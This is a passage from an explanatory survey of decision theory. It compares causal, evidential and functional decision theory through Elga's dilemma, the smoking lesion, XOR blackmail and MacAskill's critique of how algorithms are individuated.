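A backtracker might answer that nobody could be that sure of the exact state of the early universe. Williamson and Sandgren, who give a similar case, reply that causal theorists already take Newcomb's problem seriously, which is also far-fetched.

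### Elga's dilemma

In *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, Elga (2021) proves that no way of supposing an act gives causal theorists the verdicts they want on all of these bets. The proof covers any theory that values each act by its expected utility on the supposition that the agent performs it, including EDT and the standard versions of CDT.

Elga's agent thinks that a deterministic theory D is more likely true than false. H is the claim that the state of the world at the first moment of 1900, together with D, entails that the agent now raises its hand. Elga compares two problems in which the agent has the same two acts and the same probabilities:

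- *Betting on the laws.* Raising its hand endorses D, and keeping it down denies D. The agent gets 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
- *Newcomb on the past.* The agent gets a large prize M if H is true, whatever it does, and a small prize T if it keeps its hand down.

It seems that the agent should raise its hand when it bets on the laws, because it thinks D is probably true. In Newcomb on the past, H corresponds to the full box and T to the guaranteed thousand. The agent gets T by keeping its hand down and cannot influence H, so a causal theorist will want it to keep its hand down.

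No single way of supposing gives both answers. If H were even slightly more probable on the supposition that the hand goes up, a large enough M would outweigh T. To recommend keeping the hand down for every M and T, a theory must therefore make H at least as probable on the supposition that the hand stays down. The following inequalities then hold, where P with a subscript is the agent's probability on the supposition of that act:

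P_up(D) ≤ P_up(H) ≤ P_down(H) ≤ P_down(not D)

The first step holds because if the hand goes up and D is true, then H is true. The last step holds because if the hand stays down and H is true, then D is false. P_up(D) is the chance of winning by endorsing D, and P_down(not D) is the chance of winning by denying it. So denying D is at least as good as endorsing it, however confident the agent is that D is true.

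EDT avoids the difficulty because it recommends raising one's hand in Newcomb on the past, just as it recommends one-boxing. Backtracking gives the same advice, since it makes H depend on the act. Supposing a small miracle leads to the bad verdict about the laws. Elga also considers using different suppositions in different problems, so that the agent holds the laws fixed when it bets on the laws and the past fixed when it bets on the past. It is hard to say which features of a problem determine the right supposition, particularly when the problem combines the two bets.

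Another response is to accept that the agent need not endorse D. Christopher Hitchcock has described a theory based on counterfactual dependence, and Brian Hedden, who devised the example of the broken window, argues that decision theory should rest on counterfactuals rather than causation. If we evaluate those counterfactuals with small miracles, the laws depend counterfactually on the act even though the act does not cause them to be different. An agent who denies D is then responding to a dependence that is relevant under the theory. This position is consistent, and the window example suggests that counterfactuals matter more than causes. But under the same theory, you should take $1 instead of $10 in Gallow's bet even while you are certain that no miracle will happen. This counterfactual therefore seems to be the wrong one to base a choice on.

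James Joyce questions whether these cases are decisions. As Fusco explains Joyce's view, if D is true, then one of the acts is impossible for the agent, though the agent doesn't know which. The agent can therefore ignore the possibility that D is true and consider only what to do if D is false. Ahmed answers responses of this type by arguing that if CDT does not apply to agents whose acts the past determines, then any evidence for determinism is evidence that CDT does not apply to us.

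### Fusco's reply

Fusco rejects Elga's assumption that the agent has the same probabilities in both problems. The agent may start with the same probabilities, but the prizes affect what it expects to do, which affects what it believes about the past. The more it expects to raise its hand, the more confident it becomes of H. Its probabilities can therefore differ between the two problems by the time it acts.

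Fusco illustrates this with the woman choosing between $10 in Hoboken and $15 in Secaucus, who stays if she follows Skyrms's process. In a second problem, a predictor has put $20 in her bank account if it predicted she would stay, and she gets $5 in Secaucus in any case. This is a Newcomb problem, so according to CDT she should go to Secaucus. No single set of final probabilities would support both choices, but she can reach both from the same starting probabilities.

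If she faces both offers at once, the payoffs add up to a new problem:

| | Prediction: Hoboken | Prediction: Secaucus |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Hoboken | $30 | $0 |
| Go to Secaucus | $25 | $20 |

Neither choice dominates, so a causal theorist can recommend either without giving up two-boxing. The agent starts out 25% confident that she will go to Secaucus. The choices have equal value at 20%, and because she starts above that, Skyrms's process leads her to go. Fusco treats the combination of Elga's two problems in the same way.

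The New Jersey example works, but the reply does not seem to carry over to Elga's bet on the laws. As long as the agent holds the past fixed, H has the same probability on both suppositions and, by the inequalities above, denying D is at least as good as endorsing it, however confident the agent becomes about its act. Endorsing D can be better only if the agent stops holding the past fixed, and Fusco deliberately avoids saying whether the past or the laws would have been different. The New Jersey example doesn't raise this difficulty, because the woman can hold both predictions fixed without contradiction.

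### Keeping both the past and the laws

Gallow wants to keep the claims that no law would have been violated and that the initial conditions would have been the same, which means giving up claim 4, that whatever follows from what would have been so would also have been so. You can then say that the universe would have begun in the same state and obeyed the same laws, and that you would have chosen differently, without accepting everything these claims jointly entail. The agent now takes bet A both on miracles and on the early universe, and wins $10 each time.

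Williamson and Sandgren offer two ways of holding the laws fixed in the scientist's bet. One uses impossible worlds, which are descriptions of how things could not be. The nearest world where the scientist acts otherwise has the same past and laws as ours, even though that past and those laws determine a different act. To keep such worlds useful, they count a world as more distant the more impossibilities it contains. For example, a world where Hobbes secretly squared the circle and everything else stayed the same is closer to ours than one where every statement is true. The contradiction therefore stays near the moment of choice, and the scientist does best by endorsing whichever theory is more likely to be true.

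Williamson and Sandgren's other method needs no impossible worlds. They interpret the scientist's claim as about the laws of the actual world, whichever world the scientist would have been in after acting otherwise. A denial would still have been false of our world, even if it would have required a miracle. They deny that betting on the laws of whatever world the act would bring about is a coherent decision problem.

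But if we hold both the past and the laws fixed, P has the same truth value whatever Suzie does, and according to CDT she should still raise her hand. Williamson and Sandgren accept this and add a stranger example. Taking a bet loses you $10 if you actually take it and wins you $100 if you actually don't. Declining it costs nothing. If you think you are unlikely to take the bet, and you hold fixed what you actually do, then according to CDT you should take it.

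To deal with these cases, they use a modified theory they introduced in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*. The agent ignores any outcome it knows would violate the actual laws, and calculates with the rest. Suzie ignores the outcome where P is true and she raises her hand, and the one where P is false and she lowers it. In the remaining outcomes, she loses $1 if she raises her hand and gains $1 if she lowers it, so she lowers it.

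This gives the right answers, but accepting it concedes a good deal to CDT's critics. In the prisoner's dilemma discussed earlier, the players are two exact copies of a deterministic program. If a copy knows that the laws rule out one cooperating while the other defects, it should apparently ignore those outcomes too. Only the outcomes where both do the same would remain, so it would cooperate. A causal theorist may welcome this result, but the dominance argument would no longer settle what exact copies should do.

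### Does causal theory also need impossible suppositions?

Critics of functional decision theory object that it asks an agent to suppose something mathematically impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares reply, under the heading "Impossible Interventions", that CDT has the same fault. Suppose a perfect predictor left the opaque box empty and someone took both boxes. If he says that he would have left with nothing had he taken only the opaque box, he is imagining that a predictor he knows to be perfect made a mistake. They also argue that a deterministic agent can perform only one act, just as a function can have only one output for a given input. If we may not imagine a different output, they say, we may not imagine a different act either.

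Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, denies that CDT involves anything impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a causal theorist as changing the agent's bodily act while holding fixed what its decision function does, but Schwarz questions whether anyone has ever proposed this. Schwarz says that when we ask what would happen if you took one box, we imagine that your decision process told you to take one box. The theories of Lewis, Joyce and Skyrms certainly do not appeal to impossible scenarios, Schwarz adds, and Pearl's probably doesn't either.

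Schwarz seems to be right about a human being who chooses differently because of a small miracle. The miracle can happen early enough for the person to deliberate differently, and no contradiction follows. The predictor makes a mistake in that world, which is possible even if the predictor is always right in the actual world.

A robot running a known program is a harder case, because no consistent world contains that program correctly returning a different answer on the same observations. A causal theorist can still suppose that a transistor misfires and the robot's arm takes one box. The machine then briefly fails to run its program, which breaks the actual laws of nature but is not contradictory. FDT requires supposing that the program's own output is different, which contradicts mathematics. So Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison is only partly right. Determinism rules out both suppositions,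 but the causal one describes a consistent world.

The causal theorist has this advantage only if supposing a different act yields a consistent world, as it does with small miracles. A causal theorist who reads the scientist's bet as a bet on the actual laws can keep the advantage, but one who uses Williamson and Sandgren's impossible worlds cannot, because the agent then supposes a contradiction whenever it considers an act it is determined not to perform.

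## What if supposing an act is supposing that one learns of it?

Evidential decision theory avoids having to choose between miracles, a different past and impossible worlds. An agent supposes an act by asking what it would believe if it learned that it had performed the act. Richard Jeffrey gave the theory its standard form, in which acts, states of the world and outcomes are all propositions. The agent can therefore give a probability to "I take one box" just as it can to "the box is full". The value of an act *a* is:

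EU(*a*) = Σ P(*s* | *a*) × U(*a* & *s*)

The sum runs over the states *s*, and P(*s* | *a*), the probability of *s* conditional on *a*, equals P(*s* & *a*) divided by P(*a*). Conditioning on an act discards the worlds in which the agent doesn't perform it, so the agent needs no counterfactuals. In every world that remains, the past and the laws are consistent with the act. So according to EDT, Suzie, the determinist who bets on the distant past, should lower her hand and win $1.

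In Newcomb's problem, with a predictor who is right 99% of the time whichever choice the agent makes, the values are:

EU(one box) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

EU(two boxes) = 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

Lewis's causal formula yields these figures only if the states are listed in a way he ruled out. Jeffrey's formula gives the same answer however the states are listed, as Khan (2023) points out in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*. An evidential agent can divide the possibilities by whether the box is full or by whether the prediction is right, and one-boxing is worth $990,000 either way.

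### The case for conditioning

The main argument for EDT is that it values an act at what the agent should expect to get by performing it. Joe Carlsmith's *Can you control the past?* argues for this using exact copies of a deterministic program. An agent that follows CDT and expects its copy to defect values cooperating at far less than the $1,000,000 it would get, and Carlsmith thinks it is silly to choose using a figure one knows to be wrong.

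Carlsmith also imagines the two copies in identical rooms light-years apart, each with a whiteboard. If one copy wants certain words to appear on the other's board, it only has to write them on its own board. No signal passes between the rooms, but Carlsmith considers this a form of control that an agent should take into account.

Carlsmith also takes an argument from Gary Drescher in which someone rehearses Newcomb's problem with play money. She can play as many times as she likes, and she tries tricks such as reaching for one box and grabbing the second at the last moment. The opaque box is full every time she takes it alone and empty every time she takes both. By the time she faces the real boxes, she will probably feel that she knows what each choice leads to. A causal theorist can reply that in every rehearsal where she took one box, she would have made $1,000 more by taking both. Carlsmith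 admits he has no deep answer to this, but still favours one-boxing.

Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT at book length in *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), denies that agents need a concept of causation that observers can do without. In *Causal Decision Theory and the agent's perspective*, he rejects the view, held by many philosophers, that watching the world reveals only correlations while acting in it forces us to care about causes as well. He adds that separating the two perspectives leads to dynamic inconsistency, in which an agent makes plans that it will later want to abandon.

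EDT also gives stable advice in the problems about Death's appointment book. If fleeing Damascus costs $1, the man stays. If he can buy the truly random coin or climb Olympus, he does, because the alternatives would leave him with nothing. Soares and Levinstein reject EDT but agree that it gets these cases right, though they think it does so for the wrong reason.

### The smoking lesion and managing the news

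The usual objection to EDT concerns acts that indicate something bad without causing it. In the smoking lesion problem, smoking is harmless, but an arterial lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99% of those who have it a fatal cancer. Only 1% of people without the lesion get this cancer. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000.

| | No cancer | Cancer |
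|---|---|---|
| Refrain | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Smoke | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The payoffs are the same as in Newcomb's problem. In the model that Yudkowsky and Soares use, the agent believes that people smoke if and only if they have the lesion. Under EDT, the expected value of refraining is $990,000 and that of smoking is $11,000, so the agent refrains. But refraining doesn't affect whether the agent has the lesion, and the agent would be $1,000 better off smoking in either case. Lewis called this "an irrational policy of managing the news" and compared it to the behaviour of an ostrich.

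Gibbard and Harper argued that a rational agent must treat the two problems alike, either one-boxing and not smoking or two-boxing and smoking. Many people would rather one-box and smoke. Yudkowsky defends that combination by imagining a causal agent that can bind itself in advance. The agent would commit to one-boxing before the predictor makes her forecast, because this would make the million much more likely. It would refuse to commit to abstaining from smoking, because abstaining would not prevent cancer. So the problems differ in a way that matters even to a causal agent, and functional decision theorists build on this difference.

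Carlsmith answers Lewis's charge by pointing out how hard it is to manage the news about things one can't influence. If you are rational and 70% confident that your candidate lost yesterday's election, scribbling a victory headline on the morning paper will not change your confidence. Ahmed makes a similar reply, reported in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein 2024). He thinks a theory deserves Lewis's charge if it recommends manipulating one's beliefs directly, for example with a pill that makes everything seem fantastic. EDT does not recommend the pill, because it is evaluated using the agent's present beliefs, and taking it is no evidence that things are fantastic.

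The objection therefore needs a case where the act really is evidence about something the agent cannot influence. Whether the smoking lesion is such a case depends on what the agent knows about itself.

### The tickle defence

Carlsmith borrows an example from Ahmed about someone who wakes to find all her clocks broken and wonders whether to run to work. People who run to work are usually late already, but many of them run because they have seen the time. She hasn't, and she knows her own reasons for running, so it doesn't follow that running would be a sign that she is late.

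Ellery Eells turned this kind of reasoning into a general defence of EDT, called the tickle defence. The name comes from an imaginary Newcomb problem in which the agent feels a tickle in her little finger if and only if the million is in the box. Once she has noticed whether there is a tickle, her choice gives her no further evidence about the money. Real agents have no such tickle, but Eells argued that a rational agent always knows its own beliefs and desires, and that this knowledge plays the same role.

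Eells assumed that the lesion can make a rational person smoke only by giving her beliefs and desires that make smoking seem best. Let T be a full description of her beliefs and desires. Given T, the lesion makes no further difference to whether she smokes:

P(smoke | T & lesion) = P(smoke | T & no lesion)

Probabilistic independence works in both directions, so smoking gives someone who knows T no further evidence about the lesion:

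P(lesion | T & smoke) = P(lesion | T & refrain)

If she notices that she wants to smoke, she has already received the bad news. Smoking gives her no further bad news, so smoking is also worth $1,000 more than refraining under EDT.

The defence works only for agents that know themselves well enough. A lesion might change someone's utilities without her being able to tell, even as she uses them to decide. In that case EDT does seem to recommend not smoking. Paul Christiano accepts this result, arguing that any decision procedure can lead to a choice that looks bad if the agent doesn't know a critical fact. Carlsmith is less sure, because this seems like a mistake an agent should be able to avoid even without fully understanding itself.

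Yudkowsky and Soares, themselves critics of EDT, think the smoking lesion is unfair to it. If everyone followed EDT, nobody would smoke, and smoking would not be correlated with the lesion. For the correlation to exist, an EDT agent must live among people who decide differently, without knowing that it differs from them. They suggest that philosophers give up the example.

### Two-boxing evidentialists

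The same defence may lead EDT to recommend two-boxing. The predictor must base her forecast on some feature of the agent. If this feature influences the choice only through the agent's beliefs and desires, and the agent knows what these are, then one-boxing is no further evidence that the box is full, so the agent may as well take the extra $1,000. Jeffrey reached a similar conclusion by arguing that the relevant beliefs are those the agent has at the end of deliberation, when it nearly knows what it will do and its act would give it little new evidence.

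Skyrms doubted that deliberation would get that far. EDT favours one-boxing as long as a full box is more probable given one-boxing than given two-boxing by more than 0.001, because 0.001 × $1,000,000 is the $1,000 in the clear box. Skyrms assumed that this gap is wide while the agent is undecided and closes as the agent becomes certain of either choice. An undecided agent therefore leans towards one-boxing, which narrows the gap. When the gap reaches 0.001, both choices have the same value and the agent stops leaning further. It is then almost sure that it will take one box, but "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts".

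*Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger 2023) changes Skyrms's assumption. In this model, the gap closes because the agent keeps learning about its own attitudes, even if it has not made up its mind. The agent may lean towards one box at first, but once the gap falls below 0.001, it moves towards taking both. Huttegger proposes this as a limited reconciliation of EDT with CDT, and accepts that the two can still conflict when an agent expects not to be fully effective.

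Khan finds that the reconciliation does not extend straightforwardly to Death in Damascus. In Newcomb's problem, Huttegger's process ends in two-boxing no matter how self-knowledge closes the gap. But in a version of Death in Damascus where survival is worth 10 and fleeing subtracts 1, the result depends on how self-knowledge does so, and under one plausible assumption the process gives no settled answer.

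An evidentialist might not want this reconciliation anyway. Carlsmith is interested in EDT largely because it recommends one-boxing and cooperating with one's copy, and thinks EDT would lose much of its appeal without those recommendations.

The tickle defence is also doubtful for exact copies. Both copies have the same desires and go through the same calculation. An agent that knows its desires perfectly but has not finished the calculation can still learn from its own choice what its copy will choose. The only self-knowledge that would remove this evidence is knowledge of the choice itself.

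### XOR blackmail

Critics who accept that the tickle defence deals with the smoking lesion have looked for cases where it can't help. Yudkowsky and Soares use one called XOR blackmail, after the logical operation "exclusive or". A homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor who is honest and always right finds out whether the rumour is true, and predicts whether the homeowner would pay $1,000 on receiving a certain letter. The predictor sends the letter, which explains the arrangement, if exactly one of these is true:

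- The house has no termites, and the homeowner will pay.
- The house has termites, and the homeowner will not pay.

Suppose the letter arrives. Conditional on paying, the homeowner is certain to have no termites and loses $1,000. Conditional on refusing, she is certain to have termites and loses $1,000,000. EDT therefore recommends paying, although paying has no effect on whether she has termites.

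If 1 house in 100 has termites, a homeowner who would pay gets the letter in the other 99 cases. Her average loss is $10,990: $10,000 from termites and $990 in payments. A homeowner who would refuse gets the letter only if her house is infested, and her average loss is $10,000. An evidential agent who could choose a policy before any letter came would choose to refuse, but once she has received the letter, EDT recommends paying.

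Yudkowsky and Soares say that the agent pays even if she knows everything about her own desires. Ratification doesn't stop her either, because she still prefers to pay when she expects to pay. The reason seems to be that the letter concerns what she will actually do. Knowing her inclinations could stop her act from being evidence about the termites if the predictor had only read those inclinations and could be wrong about someone who acted against them, but not if the predictor is never wrong about the act.

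*Anthropic uncertainty in the evidential blackmail problem* replies on behalf of EDT that blackmail is a kind of attack. Someone who hated causal decision theorists could make them poorer too, so losing money to an attacker doesn't show that a theory is bad. It also notes that people who pay ransoms often think they are better off for it. The argument about attackers is right when they pick their victims by theory, but the blackmailer in this case only needs to know whether the homeowner will pay.

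Carlsmith, who is sympathetic to EDT, considers XOR blackmail the most damaging case against it, and compares that case with a more aggressive scheme. Once a year, the predictor forecasts whether the homeowner will pay on receiving a letter, puts termites in her house if it predicts she won't, and then sends the letter either way. By the time she reads it, it is too late to affect the termites. EDT still recommends paying, and people who pay stay free of termites, while causal agents get them every year. Paying seems more sensible here than in XOR blackmail, perhaps because in XOR blackmail a tendency to pay changes only how often letters arrive.

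Isaacs and Levinstein describe a case with no unusual predictor. A prisoner's captors have tossed a fair coin, and will release him if it landed heads and torture him if it landed tails. He spends two rounds in a cell, and in each round a light flashes red or green. The light is 90% likely to be red if the coin landed tails and 10% likely if it landed heads. Whenever he sees red, he can pay $1 to ensure any later flash is also red. The captors erase his memory after each round, and he is certain he will decide the same way every time he sees red.

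He now sees a red light. If he doesn't pay, he should be 90% confident that he will be tortured. If he pays, this may be the second round, and the light may be red only because he paid in the first, so red is weaker evidence of torture. Isaacs and Levinstein calculate that if he pays, in a version where the light's brightness varies so that no two flashes look alike, his confidence would be about 86.7%. EDT therefore recommends paying if he cares enough about avoiding torture, but captors torture people who pay just as often as people who don't, and those who pay end up poorer.

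The tickle defence doesn't help the prisoner, because his actual payment, not his wish to pay, weakens the evidence. Evidentialists also can't defend paying with the argument they use in Newcomb's problem, that people who follow EDT end up richer. The case depends on self-locating beliefs, because the prisoner doesn't know which round he is in, but Isaacs and Levinstein argue that all the major views of such beliefs agree about the version with varying brightness.

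### Acts that the agent is sure it won't perform

EDT also has a problem that involves no other people, which is that it requires dividing by zero when an agent is certain it won't perform an act. Yudkowsky and Soares write EDT so that the agent ignores any act with probability zero. An agent that is certain it will one-box then does so because it has no other act to consider, and an agent that is certain it will two-box does so for the same reason. Wolfgang Spohn pointed out in 1977 that such an agent will perform any act it starts out certain it will perform. If it is certain it will take $1 instead of $100, it takes the $1. An agent that can predict itself perfectly may therefore rule out its alternatives before it has compared them. Agents that reason by formal proof have a related difficulty with conditionals about acts they can prove they won't perform.

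Evidentialists usually reply that nobody should be completely certain of what they will do, if only because a cosmic ray might disturb their brain. Yudkowsky and Soares turn this reply into a new problem, in which an agent must choose between $1 and $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will make the agent do the opposite of what it would otherwise have done, in which case it must pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up.

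Suppose the agent is nearly certain that it will take the $1. It then believes that if it takes the $100, a cosmic ray must have struck it. Taking the $100 is worth about −$900, so it takes the $1, as it expected. If it had been nearly certain that it would take the $100, taking the $1 would have been worth about −$999, and it would have taken the $100. Both expectations are self-fulfilling, and EDT provides no way to select the better one.

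An evidentialist could insist that a rational agent would start with the sensible expectation. Yudkowsky and Soares, following Joyce, answer that a theory of rational choice should not need someone else to work out the best act and then convince the agent that it will choose that act. If the agent must start with that expectation, its initial beliefs have to supply the answer that the decision theory was supposed to provide.

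### Should agents have credences about their own acts?

Spohn and Isaac Levi think an agent should not assign probabilities to the options it is choosing between. Levi summed this up by saying that deliberation crowds out prediction. If they are right, Jeffrey's formula has a problem with every act, because P(*a*) does not exist while the agent is choosing. The tickle defence also has a problem, at least in the versions by Skyrms and Huttegger, which track how confident the agent is that it will take both boxes.

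One argument for the view is that bets cannot measure someone's confidence about her own present acts. Decision theorists often measure confidence in a claim by the odds at which someone would bet on it, but a bet on one's own present act only adds a prize to the act. If a friend offers you $50 to go to the cinema tonight, whether you accept depends on whether $50 makes the trip worthwhile, not on how likely you thought you were to go. Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, show that this holds generally in Frank Ramsey's theory of probability, which defines confidence by choices among bets. A second argument is that probabilities for one's own present acts would be useless, because they could play no part in the choice.

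Włodek Rabinowicz criticises both arguments in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002). In a passage that Liu and Price quote, he says the betting argument shows only that probabilities and betting odds are less tightly connected than they seem. A person can be fairly confident that she will go to the cinema even if no bet could measure her confidence. Levi replied in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, objecting to how Rabinowicz had formulated the thesis. Alan Hájek also rejects the thesis in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), and suggests many uses for probabilities of one's own acts. He argues that if one could not rationally assign probabilities to some claims, the usual definition of conditional probability would be threatened, and so would much else in the theory of rational belief.

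In *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019), Amanda Askell considers the weaker claim that it isn't always possible to predict what a free agent will do, even with full information about the agent and its situation and even if the agent doesn't choose at random. This would limit what anyone can predict about an agent, but would not stop the agent from having probabilities for its own acts.

Liu and Price think much of the dispute is about words. Joyce, who opposes Levi, counts an agent's intentions as a kind of belief, while Ramsey distinguished the two. Joyce also holds that a deliberating agent may "legitimately ignore" any evidence about what she is likely to do, and Liu and Price think this is essentially what Levi's side wanted to say.

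Evidentialists can follow Ramsey and keep conditional probabilities without assigning probabilities to acts. Ramsey thought someone could have a degree of belief in *q* given *p* without a definite degree of belief in *p*, if *p* is something she is deciding whether to make true. An evidentialist can therefore treat P(*s* | *a*) as basic instead of calculating it by division. This avoids division by zero, but it doesn't explain what the conditional probability should be.

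In the choice between $1 and $100, an agent that may ignore its record of taking the $1 no longer has to treat taking the $100 as a sign of a cosmic ray. It still needs a probability for a cosmic ray given that it takes the $100. This probability should be as low as it would be if the agent took the $1, because taking the $100 doesn't cause cosmic rays. But that is a judgement about what the choice influences, and evidentialists had hoped to do without such judgements.

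## What is supposed when an agent's algorithm is said to give a different output?

Functional decision theorists accept that an agent needs to judge what its choice influences, but they don't limit influence to causal influence. They treat the agent's decision process as carrying out a fixed mathematical function, which takes beliefs, goals and observations as inputs and returns an act. An agent following functional decision theory considers a different act by supposing that this function returns that act for the same inputs. Under that supposition, the agent changes whatever depends on the function's output and holds everything else fixed.

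*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* puts this in symbols. Suppose the agent's function *f* returns act *b* in situation *x*. When the agent considers another act *c*, it asks what would happen if *f*(*x*) = *c*, not what would happen if it ran a different function. Since *f* is fixed and returns *b* in *x*, it cannot return *c* there, so the question involves a counterpossible, a conditional whose "if" clause could not be true.

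### Two calculators

Yudkowsky and Soares explain the dependence with two calculators on opposite sides of the world, both adding 6288 and 1048. Someone who sees one display 7336 can be fairly sure that the other does too, even though neither affects the other and their designs may differ. A cosmic ray could make one go wrong, but as long as both work, arithmetic guarantees that they agree. The calculators don't need a shared history either, since humans and aliens could have discovered arithmetic independently and built them at opposite ends of the universe.

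When two systems compute the same function, Yudkowsky and Soares say that their behaviour "subjunctively depends" on that function. Soares and Levinstein add that such systems have identical results for logical rather than causal reasons, even under counterfactual suppositions. Mere correlation is not subjunctive dependence. If a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, the one in Tokyo would still have been pink if someone had bought a green one in Paris. Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. For example, a scribe who copies down what the Paris calculator displays would have written something else if it had displayed something else.

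A predictor resembles the second calculator if she forecasts the agent's choice by modelling how the agent decides. Her model might be a computer simulation, a mental picture or some notes on scratch paper. If the model is perfect and the agent is deterministic, the model always gives the same answer as the agent. If the model is imperfect, the two answers are still connected, but less strongly.

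Yudkowsky and Soares also describe the difference from CDT in terms of types and tokens. If someone writes the word "yes" three times, she has written three tokens of one type. A causal agent supposes a change to a single token, its own act here and now, while a functional agent supposes a change to the type, so all its tokens change together. This way of talking suggests that the agent and the predictor both implement the same abstract object, but Yudkowsky and Soares take no position on whether such objects exist.

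### A graph with a node for the function

FDT borrows Pearl's method of setting one variable in a graph and updating whatever lies downstream, but applies it to a different variable:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | do(FDT(P, G, *x*) = *a*)) × U(*o*)

P is the agent's probability function, G is its graph and *x* is what it has observed. FDT(P, G, *x*) is a variable in the agent's model that stands for the act the FDT procedure returns on those inputs. CDT's formula has do(Act = *a*) where FDT's has do(FDT(P, G, *x*) = *a*).

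The agent's model therefore contains a variable whose name refers to the model itself. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this harmless. An agent can have a variable for the output without knowing its value, just as someone can write down "6288 + 1048" before working it out. A theorem that Stephen Kleene published in 1938 also shows how to build data structures that describe themselves. It is harder to define the operation they would need, which takes any logical sentence, makes it true and adjusts everything else to fit. They don't know how to define it, so they assume that the agent already has a graph of how mathematical facts bear on the rest of the world.

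For Newcomb's problem, the graph has arrows

- from the function's output to the agent's act,
- from the function's output to the prediction,
- from the prediction to the contents of the opaque box, and
- from the act and the contents to the payoff.

The causal agent's graph is similar, but it has the agent's disposition in place of the function's output. The causal agent intervenes on the act, which has no arrow to the box. The functional agent intervenes on the function's output, which is upstream of both the act and the box. If it sets the output to "one box", the opaque box is 99% likely to be full and the choice is worth $990,000 in expectation. If it sets the output to "two boxes", the opaque box is 1% likely to be full and the choice is worth $11,000.

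This agent does not change its mind at the last moment, even though it knows that it follows FDT and will one-box, and is therefore already 99% sure that the box is full. When it considers taking both boxes to get the extra $1,000, it supposes that its function returned "two boxes" and that the predictor foresaw this. In that scenario the box is probably empty, however confident the agent is that the actual box is full.

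In FDT's graph of the twin prisoner's dilemma, arrows run from the function's output to both twins' acts. If the output is "cooperate", each twin gets $1,000,000, and if it is "defect", each gets $1,000, so an FDT agent cooperates. EDT also recommends cooperating, because cooperating is evidence that the twin will cooperate. An FDT agent instead supposes that a different output would change the twin's act as well as its own, since the same function determines both.

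Death in Damascus also becomes simple if whoever wrote Death's appointment book modelled the man's reasoning. The book then names whichever city the man's function returns. He expects to die in either city, so, like an evidential agent, he doesn't pay to flee but would buy the random coin or climb Olympus. He never thinks he would have survived in the other city, so he doesn't keep changing his mind as the causal agent does.

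Causal theorists will object that one-boxing and climbing Olympus are dominated. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that each theory has its own notion of dominance, because comparing two acts "in the same state" requires a view about what stays the same when the act changes. If we hold fixed the link between act and prediction, two-boxing does not dominate. They are right that the dominance argument can't be a neutral test between the theories, because it assumes that the box's contents should stay fixed.

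### Why the agent one-boxes and smokes

FDT differs from EDT in the smoking lesion problem. Yudkowsky and Soares model the lesion as changing what the agent wants. Someone with the lesion values smoking at $1,000, someone without it values smoking at −$1, and the agent can't tell which kind of person she is. Since her goals are among the function's inputs, her graph needs a separate output for each set of goals. The lesion determines which output controls her body.

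Suppose that she does have the smoker's goals, although she doesn't know it. Let *p* be her probability of having the lesion, and let *q* be the probability that she would smoke if she had the other goals. She has a 1% chance of avoiding cancer with the lesion and a 99% chance without it, and avoiding cancer is worth $1,000,000. She compares these expected values:

| | Lesion (probability *p*) | No lesion (probability 1 − *p*) |
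|---|---|---|
| Function returns "smoke" | $11,000 | $990,000 + *q* × $1,000 |
| Function returns "refrain" | $10,000 | $990,000 + *q* × $1,000 |

The right-hand column is the same in both rows because, without the lesion, a different output would control her body. *p* is also the same in both rows because no arrow runs from the function's output to the lesion. Smoking is therefore better by *p* × $1,000, so she smokes.

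Causal and evidential agents each treat Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion problem alike. A functional agent needs a different graph for each, because only Newcomb's problem has a predictor that works out what the agent will do.

The same distinction helps in two other cases that are difficult for EDT. An agent choosing between $1 and $100 takes the $100, because the output of its function does not affect cosmic rays. A homeowner who receives the XOR blackmail letter refuses to pay, because a different output would change how likely she was to receive the letter but not whether she had termites.

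These verdicts all depend on where the arrows go. If someone drew an arrow from the function's output to the cancer, an agent following FDT would stop smoking. Yudkowsky and Soares say that inferring such arrows from observation and experiment is perhaps the largest open problem for FDT, and that it may not be possible within Pearl's framework.

### When do two systems run the same algorithm?

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill argues that there may be no fact about whether two machines run the same algorithm. He compares an ordinary calculator with a foreign one that shows a minus sign whenever ours doesn't and omits it whenever ours shows one. For 6288 + 1048, the foreign calculator displays −7336. If the minus sign has its usual meaning there, the calculator works out the sum and then reverses its sign, which is a different algorithm. If people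 there write positive numbers with a minus sign, the two calculators run the same algorithm in different notations.

MacAskill thinks there is no deeper fact about which description is right, since people can interpret the outputs of the two physical processes either way. The same would apply to an agent and a predictor's simulation of it. The agent should one-box if we interpret the simulation as running the agent's algorithm, and two-box if we interpret it as running a different one.

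A commenter on the critique replies that the two calculators are isomorphic, meaning that a simple relabelling turns one into the other, and that this is all FDT needs. If a predictor's simulation works in French, the agent says "one box" when the simulation says "une boîte". The agent can compare the outcome of "one box" and "une boîte" with the outcome of "two boxes" and "deux boîtes" without settling whether the French and English versions are really the same algorithm.

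A 2026 essay, *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, endorses MacAskill's argument, and one response to it replaces interpretation with proof. Suppose that two twins play a prisoner's dilemma, one in a red room and one in a blue room. The first twin's program is written in the language C. The second twin's is written in an invented language that is just like C except that capital and small letters have swapped roles. The twin in the red room can reason as follows:

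1. Assume that my program returns "cooperate" here.
2. If I swap "red" and "blue" throughout the record of this computation, it is still a valid computation. So my program also returns "cooperate" in the blue room.
3. Translating a program between the two languages never changes what it does. So my twin, who is in the blue room, cooperates.

By the same steps, the agent infers that if it defects, its twin does too, so it cooperates. On this view, two computations are linked if knowing the result of one helps work out the result of the other. With calculators, we often know both answers already, so the link doesn't help. But an agent that is still deliberating doesn't know its own output, so the link can always help it.

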